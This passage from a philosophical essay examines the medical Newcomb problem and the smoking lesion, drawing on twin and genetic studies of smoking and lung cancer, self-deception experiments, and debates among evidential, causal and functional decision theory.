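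Hjelmborg, Korhonen and colleagues later followed 115,407 twins from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden for a median of 28.5 years (*Lung cancer, genetic predisposition and smoking*). They used some of the same registries, so this isn't wholly independent evidence. In 3,274 identical pairs, one twin had smoked and the other never had. In 40 of those pairs, exactly one twin got lung cancer, and in 35 of the 40 it was the smoker. Using a model that accounts for timing, they estimated that the smoker's risk was 5.4 times the other twin's, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.1 to 14.0. For fraternal pairs, the estimate was 5.0 times. If shared genes had explained much of the association between smoking and lung cancer, the ratio should have been smaller in identical pairs than in fraternal ones.

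Hjelmborg and colleagues concluded that they could "finally put this issue to rest". They still attributed about 37 percent of the variation in susceptibility to lung cancer to genes among pairs in which both twins had smoked, under their preferred assumptions. Fisher was right that genes influence both smoking and lung cancer, but he was wrong to think that they could account for the connection between the two.

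### A gene linked to both smoking and cancer

In 2008, three teams found what looked like Fisher's gene. They compared hundreds of thousands of points in the DNA of people with and without lung cancer, or of heavier and lighter smokers, and all three identified the same stretch of chromosome 15, called 15q25. It contains genes for the receptors that nicotine acts on. Each copy of the risky variant raised the odds of lung cancer by about 30 percent. Thorgeir Thorgeirsson's team thought this was mainly because carriers smoked more, while Rayjean Hung's and Christopher Amos's teams thought the variant mostly raised the risk in some other way.

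Later studies confirmed both associations. *Bridging the clinical gaps* summarises a meta-analysis of 38,617 smokers, in which the odds of being a heavy smoker were a third higher for each copy of a variant in this region (odds ratio 1.33). *Chromosome 15q25 (CHRNA3-CHRNA5) Variation Impacts Indirectly on Lung Cancer Risk* reports odds ratios of 1.43 and 1.32 for lung cancer among smokers for two variants, and each copy was associated with smoking about one extra cigarette a day.

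One cigarette a day seems too little to explain a 30 percent increase in the odds. Researchers estimated how much of the link runs through smoking with mediation analysis, which divides an association into a part that passes through an intermediate factor and a part that doesn't. Tyler VanderWeele and colleagues (2012) pooled four studies and found that the number of cigarettes people smoked accounted for only 2 to 3 percent of the extra risk. When they allowed for large errors in the smoking data, the share rose to between 9 and 13 percent. *Role of Nicotine Dependence on the Relationship between Variants in the Nicotinic Receptor Genes and Risk of Lung Adenocarcinoma* used nicotine dependence as the intermediate factor instead, in 661 patients and 1,347 other people with a history of smoking, and put its share of the extra risk at about 15 percent.

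These low figures may be due more to the measurements than to the gene. *Causation, mediation and explanation* warns that if researchers measure the intermediate factor badly, they will underestimate how much of the effect passes through it. Two people who smoke 20 cigarettes a day can take in quite different amounts of smoke. Marcus Munafò and colleagues (2012) therefore measured cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, in the blood of 2,932 smokers. Carriers had more of it than their cigarette counts would suggest. Munafò and colleagues predicted an odds ratio of 1.31 for lung cancer from the difference in cotinine alone, almost exactly what genetic studies had observed. They concluded that most of the link, and perhaps all of it, runs through exposure to tobacco. That seems the better explanation, because the number of cigarettes people remember smoking is a poor measure of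 how much smoke they inhaled.

### Why carriers are not in Fred's position

Even if the low figures were right, a carrier deciding whether to smoke would not face a medical Newcomb problem, because smoking would still cause cancer. In the Nordic study, the risk of getting lung cancer before age 80 was 0.6 percent for people who had never smoked and 5.7 percent for people who were smoking when the study began. EDT and CDT can both take that into account, and both recommend not smoking for someone with Fred's preferences.

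Even if part of the gene's effect doesn't come from making people smoke more, it may still depend on their smoking. Hjelmborg and colleagues mention that one of the 15q25 variants is linked to lung cancer only in smokers. *A Flexible Bayesian Model for Studying Gene–Environment Interaction* found that smoking seemed to multiply the risk more in people with a riskier genetic profile in this region. If so, a carrier has a stronger causal reason to avoid cigarettes than a non-carrier does. Fred's gene gives him no such reason, because he would get cancer whether or not he smoked.

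The real variant would also be a poor basis for a Newcomb problem because it provides such weak evidence. Suppose that a third of light smokers carry it. With an odds ratio of 1.33, about 40 percent of heavy smokers would carry it. Suppose also that the variant raises a smoker's risk of lung cancer from 5 to 6.5 percent, and that none of this increase comes from its effect on smoking. The genetic evidence from being a heavy rather than a light smoker would then raise your estimated chance of cancer by about 0.07 × 1.5 percentage points, or a tenth of a point. Given Fred's preferences, a difference smaller than one point doesn't change what EDT recommends. So even if cigarettes were harmless, this gene would not make EDT and CDT differ on how much he should smoke.

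Philosophers needed a gene that strongly influences a harmless act and is almost certain to cause a disease. A common variant that raises the odds of an act and a disease by a third each has much weaker effects than that, and common variants usually have small effects.

### Arms in cold water

Suitable genes are scarce, but psychologists can invent one, or at least tell people that an act is a sign of good health. George Quattrone and Amos Tversky (1984) did the latter in *Causal versus Diagnostic Contingencies*. Their experiment is probably the closest thing to a medical Newcomb problem that real people have faced.

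Their 38 subjects were students who thought that the experiment was about exercise and sudden changes of temperature. It went as follows:

1. Each student held an arm in very cold water for as long as she could bear.
2. She then rode an exercise bicycle for a minute.
3. During a short lecture, she learned that people have one of two types of heart, and that one type goes with better health and a longer life. About half the students heard that people with the healthy type can tolerate cold water for longer after exercise. The others heard that they tolerate it for less time.
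4. She put her arm back in the water.

Keeping your arm in cold water doesn't improve your heart, so the students had nothing to gain by faking the result. But 27 of the 38 changed their times in the direction they believed was a sign of good health. Because the two groups had heard opposite accounts of which change was healthy, a general change in tolerance after exercise can't easily explain this.

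Afterwards, only nine students admitted that they had tried to change their times, so at least 18 of the 27 who had shifted in the flattering direction denied trying to. Of the 29 students who denied trying, 20 said they believed they had the healthy type of heart, compared with only two of the nine who admitted it.

This last result fits the tickle defence well. A student who knows that she is keeping her arm in the water to get a good result also knows that the result is weak evidence about her heart. Most of the nine who were honest with themselves drew that conclusion. The others could take the result as good news only because they were unaware of their motive or wouldn't admit to it.

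So the experiment doesn't show people competently following EDT, since a competent follower would have taken her own motive into account. The students were doing something closer to cheating on a test they were marking themselves. Also, only half of them had to give up any comfort to do it, because those who believed that a short time was the healthy sign could take their arms out of the water early.

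### When people can fool themselves

In *Self-Deception Requires Vagueness* (2010), Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and York Hagmayer asked what makes this kind of cheating possible. In four experiments, they had people track dots on a screen as quickly as they could. They told some people that speed was a sign of above-average intelligence and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence. They also varied how precise the feedback was. People adjusted their speed to get the flattering diagnosis only when the feedback was vague.

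They explain this by the difference between observing an act and intervening to bring it about. If you notice that you are working quickly, you may have learned something about your mind, but if you speed up on purpose, you have learned only that you wanted to be quick. When the feedback is vague, people can deliberately change their speed and still treat it as something they merely observed, which is much harder to do when the feedback is precise.

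Fred would find it difficult to deceive himself in this way. Someone can keep her arm in the water for a few more seconds without quite deciding to, but Fred would know that he had turned down a cigarette after long deliberation. If he still wants to refrain, it must be because he accepts the argument for it. We therefore learn more from these experiments about people who drift into habits than about a person who makes a single clear choice.

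### A computer program as the predictor

Eldar Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking Through Uncertainty*, gave people a choice of that clearer kind. At the end of a session spent playing games for points on a computer, 40 students had a chance to win more. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or nothing. The students read that a program had predicted this choice by analysing their earlier ones, and had put 250 points in Box B only if it expected them to take that box alone. They also read that 92 percent of the people who took only Box B had found the points there, against 17 percent of those who took both boxes.

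For someone who adopted those percentages as her own, taking only Box B had an EDT value of 0.92 × 250 = 230 points, and taking both had a value of 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5. CDT recommended taking both, which was better by 20 points whatever the program had done. Sixty-five percent of the students took only Box B, and 35 percent took both.

Ahmed doesn't accept that the students were facing Newcomb's problem. In a passage that Neal quotes, he calls it a science-fictional situation that "never has faced and never will face any real person". The students may also have failed his requirement that participants know of nothing that sets them apart. The program had supposedly studied their choices in the earlier games, and they could remember those choices. A student who recalled playing selfishly all afternoon might guess that the program had predicted she would take both boxes. Box B would then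 probably be empty whatever she did, and taking both boxes for the extra 20 points might be the right choice even under EDT.

Neal's typicality condition raises the same difficulty. He also requires a participant's evidence about the set-up to be so strong that she ignores the possibility of being mistaken, but the students had only the experimenters' word for the program's record. Neal uses the experiment differently. He thinks uncertainty may itself incline people towards one box, which is partly why he describes in detail how a predictor could work.

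Schwarz is less demanding, and argues in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that a person faces Newcomb's problem as long as she believes someone has predicted her choice. Shafir and Tversky's students, he argues, arguably met this condition. He also describes an experiment that might work better. You have just swallowed a pill that stops you from forming memories for a few minutes. The experimenter shows you $10 in a transparent box and an opaque box that holds $1,000 or nothing, with your winnings going to a charity of your choice. She tells you that you faced the same choice yesterday, after taking the same pill, and that the opaque box holds the $1,000 only if you took that box alone yesterday. You have also watched her predict other people's choices correctly in the same way, though they could be actors.

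This design deals with the problem of the students' memories, because the prediction is based on a choice that you can't recall. Schwarz thinks many people would be more than 80 percent confident that the story was true. He also mentions Michael Resnik's suggestion that believers in predestination have long been in a similar position. If God has already decided who will be saved, a virtuous life can't change the decision, but it may be a sign of having been chosen.

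### Does it matter what most people do?

Shafir and Tversky's explanation for the 65 percent gives EDT less support than the figure alone might suggest. They based it on the games that the students had been playing, some of which were prisoner's dilemmas, with competing in the place of confessing. When students knew that the other player had competed, only 3 percent of them cooperated. When they knew that the other had cooperated, 16 percent did. When they didn't know, 37 percent did.

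Many students would have competed whether the other player had competed or cooperated, yet they cooperated when they didn't know which. This is peculiar if the other player's choice is just a fact they hadn't learned yet. Shafir and Tversky thought that people often fail to reason through each possibility when they are uncertain. They also suggested that people may act as if they could influence the other player's choice without believing that they can, which they called quasi-magical thinking.

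A follower of EDT could defend the same behaviour. While you don't know what a similar player has done, your cooperating is evidence that she cooperates too, so EDT can recommend it. Once you know her choice, yours is no further evidence about it, so you should compete. Many students followed roughly this pattern. It is a mistake according to CDT but may be sensible according to EDT, so the percentages can't show which theory is right. We would also need to know why the students chose as they did and whether their reasons were good.

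The cold-water experiment also complicates the philosophers' favourite argument against EDT, which relies on nearly everyone agreeing that it would be silly to give up a harmless pleasure for the sake of good news. Many of the students did something similar. But this doesn't show that they judged it sensible, and most of those who shifted their times wouldn't admit to trying. Critics of EDT can reasonably say that people are often tempted to manage the news but that few would defend doing so on reflection.

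Experiments can still affect the argument by weakening an intuition. If people prefer one box only because they haven't thought through what might be in it, their preference is poor evidence for EDT. Showing them the contents and finding that they change their minds wouldn't establish that this was their reason, because EDT also recommends taking both boxes once you can see inside. In a fairer test, experimenters would keep the opaque box closed, make sure people had considered both possibilities for its contents, and count how many still left the 20 points behind.

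## Could a gene act through the way a person decides?

The tickle defence assumes that the gene influences Fred through desires he can notice before he chooses. A gene could also influence his decision rule, the procedure that takes him from his beliefs and desires to a choice. Suppose carriers tend to decide as CDT recommends, and non-carriers as EDT recommends. Two people could then want a cigarette equally, believe the same things about the gene, and still choose differently. Neither could learn whether they carry the gene by examining their desires, and their choice might be the first evidence they had.

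According to Neal, Nozick discussed a gene of this kind in 1969 and seems to have found it as plausible as the others. Most versions of the story leave out such a gene. In *Functional Decision Theory*, the lesion determines whether a woman called Fiona likes smoking. Fiona follows functional decision theory (FDT), so she treats her choice as the output of a reasoning procedure and asks which output would have the best results. She uses the same procedure whether or not she has the lesion, so its output doesn't affect her chance of having the lesion, and she smokes. This analysis wouldn't apply to a lesion that replaced the procedure.

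### Do rational people share one rule?

In a 1982 passage that Neal quotes, Eells defends his assumption that a common cause can sway a rational person only through her beliefs and desires. He argues that these determine which act she will judge correct, so the cause can't change the rule she applies.

His defence of EDT depends heavily on this claim. He originally also assumed that the act and the disease are independent once we know whether the common cause is present. Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, defended EDT without that assumption, and concluded that their argument relied on the nature of rational deliberation, not of causality. A gene that changes how people deliberate threatens the part of the defence they kept.

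Neal replies that Eells needs everyone involved to be rational in an unusually strong sense. They must all have correctly worked out which decision theory is right, not just be sensible people trying to decide well. The long debate over Newcomb's problem suggests that people often fail to do this. Whichever side is right, many people on the other side have been wrong for decades despite careful thought.

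The gene that Neal has in mind influences both the rule a person follows and which rule seems rational to them. Carriers who smoke believe that they are reasoning well, and so do non-carriers who refrain. Fred therefore can't rule out the gene's influence on his rule by insisting that he is rational, and his confidence in his own reasoning is little evidence of whether he carries the gene.

### Would the gene affect people who had never heard of it?

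Ahmed has a different objection, which Neal also quotes. A realistic gene for smoking would make carriers smoke more even if they had no idea that smoking was a sign of anything. A gene that worked through the decision rule couldn't do this, because EDT and CDT usually agree. For someone with Fred's preferences, they recommend the following:

| What the person believes | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
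| Smoking causes cancer | Refrain | Refrain |
| Smoking and cancer are unrelated | Smoke | Smoke |
| A common cause explains why smokers get more cancer | Refrain | Smoke |

Switching a person from EDT to CDT changes her behaviour only in the case in the last row. A realistic gene would promote smoking among other people too, so Ahmed concludes that it must work in some other way.

Neal accepts this argument for a population in which some people don't know about the correlation or misunderstand it. He then describes a population in which everybody holds the belief in the last row. At some time in the past, they all believed that smoking and cancer were correlated but that smoking didn't cause cancer. In fact, there was no correlation. They all wanted to smoke, though much less than they wanted to avoid cancer. Some smoked and others didn't.

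Later, researchers found that a correlation between smoking and cancer had appeared. A randomised trial showed that smoking wasn't the cause, and interviews showed that smokers and non-smokers had the same beliefs and desires. Neal thinks the only remaining explanation is that some common cause makes people more likely both to get cancer and to use a rule that favours smoking.

The false belief matters because it gave people with different rules a reason to behave differently. Oesterheld's imaginary earlier study served a similar purpose. In both cases, the correlation arises only if people already believe in one. A study of ordinary smokers, most of whom think cigarettes are dangerous, therefore could not detect a gene that worked only in this way.

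Neal admits that his story is implausible, but thinks it is not much less plausible than the usual one. He also points out that Ahmed, when writing about the prisoner's dilemma, argues that a common cause affecting how people deliberate can undermine the tickle defence. That makes it harder for Ahmed to dismiss the same idea about smoking.

### Whose behaviour does the gene change?

Sjölander adds two variables to his structural model, one for the decision theory a person follows and one for her beliefs about how each act would turn out, and assumes that the lesion affects neither. For anyone who follows EDT or CDT, these two variables completely determine the act, so the lesion can influence smoking only among people who follow neither theory.

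This would make Fred's study much less relevant to him. The 18-point gap would come entirely from people who smoke on impulse, out of habit, or according to some third rule. A woman who knew that she followed EDT, and that the lesion did not influence her theory or her beliefs, would have no reason to treat her own smoking as a sign of the lesion, so EDT would let her smoke.

Sjölander says that his assumption may be reasonable but isn't necessary, since the model can let the lesion influence the theory a person follows, the person's beliefs, or both. In his model of Newcomb's problem, he allows characteristics such as age, sex and education to influence which theory a person follows.

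A gene that influences which theory people follow also changes how well followers of CDT do compared with followers of EDT. Suppose that all of Fred's 1,000 people want to smoke, and that the gene affects smoking only by influencing which theory they follow. The 250 smokers follow CDT, and 50 of them are carriers. The 750 non-smokers follow EDT, and 15 of them are carriers. Followers of CDT now average −19 and followers of EDT average −2. When the gene had no influence on the theory people followed, the averages were −5.5 for CDT and −6.5 for EDT.

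So the followers of EDT are now the ones who can ask, "Why ain'cha rich?" They are better off because fewer of them carry the gene, but following EDT doesn't cause that. A policy-maker who made everyone follow the same theory would therefore still do better with CDT.

### Can you notice your own rule?

If Fred could identify his rule before choosing, the rule might play the same part as the desire does in the tickle defence. Suppose he is certain that he follows EDT. Only 2 percent of people who follow EDT carry the gene, and by assumption the gene affects smoking only through the rule. His chance of carrying it is then 2 percent whether he smokes or refrains. Smoking is worth 0.02 × (−99) + 0.98 × 1 = −1 and refraining is worth −2, so EDT recommends smoking.

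But the followers of EDT in the study refrained. If they had all known their rule and made this calculation, they would have smoked, like the followers of CDT, and smoking would not have been correlated with the gene. The story therefore works only if most people don't know which rule they follow, or don't reason this way. Neal allows for this by saying that people may use their rule unconsciously.

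Being 99 percent sure that he follows EDT wouldn't help Fred either if he still believed that only followers of CDT smoke. If he smoked, he would have to conclude that he followed CDT after all, and his chance of carrying the gene would rise to 20 percent, still 18 points higher than if he refrained. When the gene worked through a desire, being 99 percent sure that he had the desire was just enough to make smoking permissible under EDT, because both smokers and non-smokers could have that desire.

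A commenter on *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* found a similar circularity. He imagined following timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's alternative to EDT and CDT. Following it would be good evidence that he had the gene for following it, but he wouldn't know whether that was the one-boxing gene or the two-boxing gene. If the theory led people to take one box, its followers would have the lucky gene, and it would recommend taking both boxes. If it led them to take both, they would have the unlucky gene.

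### Should you smoke anyway?

If the rule stays hidden until Fred chooses, he should refrain according to EDT and smoke according to CDT, as in his original calculations. Neal thinks Fred should smoke.

To support this, Neal describes a more ordinary situation, in which you notice that people who make what you consider rational decisions get cancer more often than people who make irrational ones. This would be surprising, but a gene might affect both reasoning and cancer, or an early cancer might affect the brain in a way that promotes rationality. Neal asks whether you would then try to avoid cancer by doing something you considered irrational, and he doubts that this even makes sense.

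Neal's smoker can still answer the taunt about dying as before. But Neal is less sure that the smoker can tell a non-smoker, "You could have done better," because the non-smoker in this story lacks what the smoker regards as the ability to reason clearly about such choices, and could have done better only by an unusual effort.

A follower of EDT may accept that Fred should refrain. Neal asks how she would then explain the common intuition, which she shares, that Fred should smoke when the gene works through a desire. She can reasonably answer that Fred's craving is already evidence that he has the gene, and refraining wouldn't change that. If the gene instead works through his rule, he doesn't yet have that evidence when he decides.

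That answer gives her a consistent position, but it doesn't explain why people already think Fred should smoke before anyone has mentioned a craving. Neal suspects that they are reasoning about causes and that the tickle defence was invented afterwards to explain their judgement. If he is right, the same causal reasoning should persuade them when the gene affects the rule. Someone already willing to give up a pleasure for the sake of good news can reject that reasoning in both cases, and Neal acknowledges that he is relying on intuitive judgements.

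### A coin that makes people

Johannes Treutlein tried to change those intuitions in *Did EDT get it right all along?*, his 2017 essay in defence of EDT. He thought Oesterheld's two-boxing gene was too vague, because nobody had said how it came to be correlated with people's choices. His own case, Coin Flip Creation, uses a direct causal influence on how a person decides.

This case prompted the test with the three gurus. Omega, whom you trust completely, tells you that it tossed a coin when it created you. If the coin landed heads, Omega made you someone who would take one box in this problem, and it filled the opaque box. If it landed tails, Omega made you someone who would take both boxes, and it left the opaque box empty. You don't know how Omega did this. It may have given you EDT or CDT, or added a single fixed rule to an otherwise ordinary human brain.

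If you take one box, you can be sure the coin landed heads. Taking one box is therefore worth $1,000,000 under EDT, and taking both is worth $1,000. Under CDT, you hold the chance of heads fixed, so if it is one half, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. FDT also recommends taking both, because the coin doesn't run your reasoning procedure, so nothing you conclude can affect how it landed.

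Treutlein thinks that one-boxing is the winning choice and that EDT correctly recommends it, unlike the causal theories and theories like FDT. The correlation need not be perfect. If Omega succeeds in making the intended kind of person 90 percent of the time, whichever way the coin lands, taking one box is worth $900,000 under EDT and taking both is worth $101,000.

Some commenters doubted that EDT was alone in recommending one box. One thought that a selfish follower of updateless decision theory would take one box too. In this theory, a relative of FDT, you choose a general policy without first taking account of what you have observed. The description of the problem implies that anyone who takes one box finds the money, and the commenter thought this was the information the theory needed. Treutlein had already said he was uncertain how the theory worked, and he wondered what advantage it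 had over EDT here if it did recommend one box.

Treutlein also considers a coin decided by a quantum event that produces equal numbers of worlds with heads and with tails. Half of Omega's creatures then take one box and become rich, and the other half take both and get $1,000. If you care equally about all of them, your choice makes no difference to the total, and Treutlein agrees that EDT is indifferent. EDT favours taking one box only if you care about being in the half that becomes rich yourself.

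### Does EDT make anyone rich?

The commenter who imagined three gurus, each teaching a different decision theory to one child from heads and one from tails, had a further objection. The child from tails who learns EDT concludes that he should take one box, and then mysteriously takes both. His action no longer matches his intention, so the commenter thought it a mistake to credit EDT with the success of the children from heads. (Another commenter remarked that this mismatch is common in real life, as when people decide to work and then waste their time.)

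Treutlein answered that Omega could have done this more neatly by making the tails child respond to arguments in a way that left him unconvinced by the EDT guru. The child would then take both boxes willingly. Treutlein jokingly suggested that a reader who still rejected his argument might be living in the tails world.

This makes the story coherent, but it doesn't help EDT win the comparison. If Omega has settled in advance which lessons the children will accept, the gurus can't influence who gets rich. If the gurus can change the children's minds, the correlation with the coin disappears, as Treutlein says. We know only that the people who take one box are the ones Omega made rich, and whether this is a reason to take one box was already in dispute.

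Another commenter objected that the problem excludes some choosers. Bob always takes one box, so Omega can't put him in the tails version. The commenter was wary of any problem that isn't compatible with every way of deciding. This would be a serious fault in a contest between decision theories, because a fair contest would give each theory the same coin toss, whereas Omega sees how the coin has landed before deciding which theories may enter.

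A different commenter used the same exclusion to argue for taking one box. On his view, an agent who takes one box never exists in the tails world, because Omega puts somebody else there. Your choice therefore settles which world you are in, and the heads world seems slightly better. Treutlein found this plausible and thought that a theory built on such reasoning might be equivalent to an updateless version of EDT. By the same reasoning, Fred would make himself someone who was never born with the gene by refraining. People who don't find that credible have no better reason to accept the argument in Omega's case.

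### Is there anything left to decide?

*No, EDT did not get it right all along*, a reply from 2022, defends FDT by arguing that Coin Flip Creation is not a proper decision problem, because its description already determines what you will do. You will take one box if the coin landed heads and both if it landed tails. Omega may even have removed FDT from the heads person, and then it makes no sense to ask what FDT should do in that case. In the tails case, the million was never available, so a follower of FDT gets $1,000 instead of nothing by taking both boxes.

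Treutlein had anticipated part of this objection. Many people told him they would have no choice if Omega had written their source code. He answered that everybody is in this position, because physics determines how we decide and what we choose. Knowing that your choice is predetermined doesn't help you make it. Even an agent who had read all of its own source code would have to treat its decision as uncertain while deliberating. Your choice is also just as determined in the original Newcomb's problem, which people still discuss as a real decision.

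The 2022 reply accepts that all our actions may be predetermined, and argues that this isn't the difficulty. In Newcomb's problem, you can still ask what decision procedure you would want to have, because the predictor responds to that procedure. In Coin Flip Creation, the coin gives you your procedure, so the question has no point. (Treutlein also describes a second version, in which Omega simulates your choice before filling the box, but the reply objects to that version for the same reason.)

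A commenter on the reply explained more clearly how Omega's creatures differ from ordinary deterministic agents. We can usually imagine an agent asking us what to do and then doing it, and even a fully deterministic agent can act differently after hearing a good argument. Omega's creatures can't, because Omega has made sure they will ignore any advice that conflicts with the coin. The commenter hesitated to call them agents at all, at least for this choice.

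The reply was less strict. If Omega gave a creature a decision theory that produced the required act, the creature could still be an agent, just as a program is when its designer gives it a decision theory in the normal way. That seems right, because a person whose reasoning reliably leads to one conclusion is still reasoning. But this weakens the claim that there is nothing to decide, because a creature that has to work out what its theory recommends doesn't know the answer beforehand.

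Treutlein's remark that the correlation needn't be perfect also offers an easy way to avoid the objection. If Omega's method works only 90 percent of the time, the coin no longer fixes the choice, and a person might listen to advice whichever way it landed. CDT still recommends taking both boxes, and EDT taking one. The case is then much like Neal's, with a coin in place of the lesion. But it is less persuasive than the original, which appealed partly because everyone who took one box was certain to find the million.

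### Does determinism matter?

Treutlein at first suggested that determinism might favour EDT. A follower of CDT considers what would happen if she took both boxes when the opaque box was full, which is impossible in Coin Flip Creation. EDT compares only complete histories that could occur, such as heads followed by one box or tails followed by both.

A commenter replied with the example of a thermostat, which reads a sensor and turns on the heating or the cooling. It influences the future temperature without violating determinism, and turning on the heater by hand doesn't change what the thermostat was set to do. So causal influence doesn't require breaking the laws of physics. Treutlein conceded that his point was probably weak and that it didn't bear on the choice between decision theories.

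Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, disagrees with those who think determinism is harmless. He argues that an agent who is sure of determinism can't deliberate consistently, because one of the two values she is trying to compare is undefined. He thinks even taking determinism seriously as a possibility causes trouble, and he concludes that decision theory, or at least CDT, requires agents who disbelieve in determinism. If he is right, the difficulty with Omega's creatures would affect every choice made by a CDT follower who is convinced that her acts are predetermined.

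Sjölander's model avoids the problem of an undefined value. Its equations determine everything a particular person does, but we can still calculate a value for the option she won't take by replacing the equation for her act. Pruss could still ask why a calculation about something impossible should guide her.

Fred's gene doesn't determine whether he will smoke, whatever else physics may determine. In his population, 23 percent of carriers don't smoke and 21 percent of non-carriers do.

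### Overriding a decision and influencing it

The worry about having no choice is more convincing when a gene overrides deliberation than when it works through it. In the smoking version of van Fraassen's case, where carriers may smoke even after deciding not to, EDT permits Fred to decide to smoke. If he has time to weigh his reasons and acts on them, he also has some evidence that the gene isn't overriding his decision.

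Schwarz notes that a craving might also make someone smoke by bypassing her rational faculties, without giving her a reason to smoke. He thinks we might then just as well leave out the craving and suppose that the gene produces the behaviour directly, which makes the case a weaker objection to EDT.

A commenter on Oesterheld's post distinguished two ways a gene could lead people to take both boxes. It might produce a brain that can't take one box, just as genes produce lungs that can't breathe water. Or it might cause its carrier to go through a particular chain of reasoning, which an observer could follow to its conclusion. He thought only the second was equivalent to having an algorithm that determines your choice. Carriers of the first gene might be unable to act on the correct answer however well they reasoned.

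Fred can't tell from his study how the gene acts, since it could produce the same rates of 20 and 2 percent by overriding people's decisions, affecting their desires or changing how they decide. The researchers would have to record what people wanted and what they decided, as well as whether they smoked. If carriers often smoked after deciding not to, the gene would be overriding their decisions. If carriers and non-carriers with the same beliefs and desires reached different decisions and then carried them out, the gene would be influencing how they decide.

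## Does a study of other people differ from a simulation of you?

Fred's researchers could look for subjects more and more like him, who want a cigarette, have read about the gene and decide the way he does. If the match were close enough, watching these people choose would be rather like running Fred's own reasoning. Many people take one box in Newcomb's problem because they think the predictor runs their reasoning, and they may wonder whether a good enough study should influence their choice too.

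A simulation here predicts your choice by running your reasoning, whereas a genetic test only reads a trait correlated with the choice. In the comments on *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, one person thought that a large study of similar people could play a "simulation-like role". Oesterheld wanted subjects similar enough for that, but different enough that calling them simulations of you would seem odd. He had wondered whether timeless decision theory might count the study as a simulation, but rejected the idea because the studies in the older medical stories would then also be simulations, at least to some degree.

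CDT and EDT don't depend on the distinction between a study of other people and a simulation of you. But some people want to take one box and also smoke, and they need to explain why a simulation should change their choice when a gene shouldn't.

### Logical dependence

Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to chew the gum in Solomon's Problem. In the online post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he sums up the theory by saying that you should choose as though you controlled the output of an abstract computation, namely the reasoning that produces your decision. To apply the theory, you take an ordinary causal diagram and add nodes for computations whose results you don't know yet, including your own decision. FDT develops the same idea.

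The idea relies on logical dependence, which links two events when the same reasoning procedure determines both. *Functional Decision Theory* explains it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, you can be almost sure that the other does too, although neither affects the other. Suppose that both calculators also happen to be pink. If the owner of one had bought a green calculator instead, the other would still be pink.

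An accurate simulation of you is like the second calculator. If your reasoning led to a different choice, the simulation's reasoning would too. A gene is more like the colour, because it stays the same whatever you conclude. (The comparison isn't perfect, since the gene influences your choice and the colours match by pure chance.)

In Newcomb's problem, Fiona draws a diagram with a node for the output of her decision procedure and arrows from that node to her act and to the prediction. When she supposes that the output is "one box", the prediction changes too. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, she values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000.

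Her diagram for the smoking lesion is more complicated:

1. The lesion determines her preferences. If she has it, smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and if she doesn't, it is worth minus $1. She can't tell which preferences she has.
2. Her procedure could therefore be running on either set of preferences, and the diagram has a separate node for the output in each case.
3. Her act depends on the lesion and on both outputs. With the lesion, she does what the first output recommends, and without it, what the second recommends.
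4. Whether she gets cancer depends on the lesion and on luck. No arrow runs to the lesion or the cancer from either output.

Suppose that Fiona has the lesion, so that the first output is the one she is working out. She supposes that it is "smoke", then that it is "refrain", and her probability of having the lesion, p, is the same both times. Avoiding fatal cancer is worth $1 million to her, and her chance of avoiding it is 1 percent with the lesion and 99 percent without. If q is the probability that the second output is "smoke", the values are:

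- Smoking: p × (10,000 + 1,000) + (1 − p) × (990,000 + 1,000q)
- Refraining: p × 10,000 + (1 − p) × (990,000 + 1,000q)

Smoking is better by $1,000p, so she smokes. The $1,000 is multiplied by p because the first output controls her act only if she has the lesion.

The diagram assumes that Fiona's reasoning and the lesion are independent, so the arithmetic doesn't prove it. The defence is that a predictor works out what she will decide, whereas a lesion causes cancer without working anything out. *Functional Decision Theory* also treats the smoking lesion as a poor test case, partly because the case requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires.

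FDT's defenders judge a decision theory by how well its followers do. Schwarz criticises this measure in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks it is rational to take both of Newcomb's boxes when they are transparent, even though almost everyone who takes only one leaves with a million dollars. But you can reject the measure and still accept that a simulation of you depends on your reasoning in a way that a gene doesn't.

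### Would you mind being forced?

The same difference shows in how you would react to being forced. If somebody forced you to chew the gum, you should be glad, because chewing would lower your risk of dying from an abscess and being forced to do it would not be evidence about whether you carry CGTA. But you would probably be angry about missing the million if somebody forced you to take both boxes.

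The anger makes sense only if the predictor knew that somebody would force you. Suppose it expected you to take one box, put in the million and left, and a bully then made you take both. You would get $1,001,000 and have no reason to be angry. The test therefore works only if the threat is in place before the prediction, whereas the timing doesn't matter with the gum. This requirement makes the test much like Yudkowsky's question about what you would want to resolve beforehand.

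By this test, as by Yudkowsky's, Oesterheld's two-boxing gene is like the chewing gum case, since being forced to take both boxes would gain you $1,000. One commenter on his post made the point with the photic sneeze reflex, which makes some people sneeze in bright light. Suppose Omega gives you $1 million if you have the gene for the reflex, then shines a light at you and gives you $1,000 if you don't sneeze. If you can hold back the sneeze, you should, even if people who manage it usually lack the gene.

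Another example in the comments involved AI programs with an arbitrary setting called TMP3. Programs in which TMP3 is "true" tend to take one box. If Omega fills the box by reading only TMP3, a program that could look up its own setting would do better to take both boxes whatever it found. But if Omega reads the whole program and correctly works out what it will do, the program can't take both boxes when Omega has predicted that it will take one.

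Another participant in the discussion saw no difference, because a program's code is its genetic code, and the players weren't allowed to look at it. A third, intermediate view was that Omega might run a short program over each player's code and be right 99 percent of the time. A player with reason to think that this program would fail on her could then choose as she liked. Such a predictor does more than read one trait but less than run the player's reasoning, so not every predictor is either a gene-reader or a simulator.

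### What if the subjects are poor simulations of you?

Neal reports that David Lewis regarded each player in a prisoner's dilemma as a simulation of the other, perhaps not a very accurate one, but accurate enough for EDT to recommend cooperating. If a fellow prisoner is a rough simulation of you, the people in a study seem to be too.

Neal objects that this kind of prediction isn't about you in particular. In his version of the dilemma, Alice and Sue are embezzlers. If Sue's choice is a guide to Alice's, it is an equally good guide to the choice of any other embezzler of the same type. A predictor that has examined Alice herself is different in this respect. But the difference doesn't show that Alice can ignore Sue, since you can learn from one calculator what a thousand others will display.

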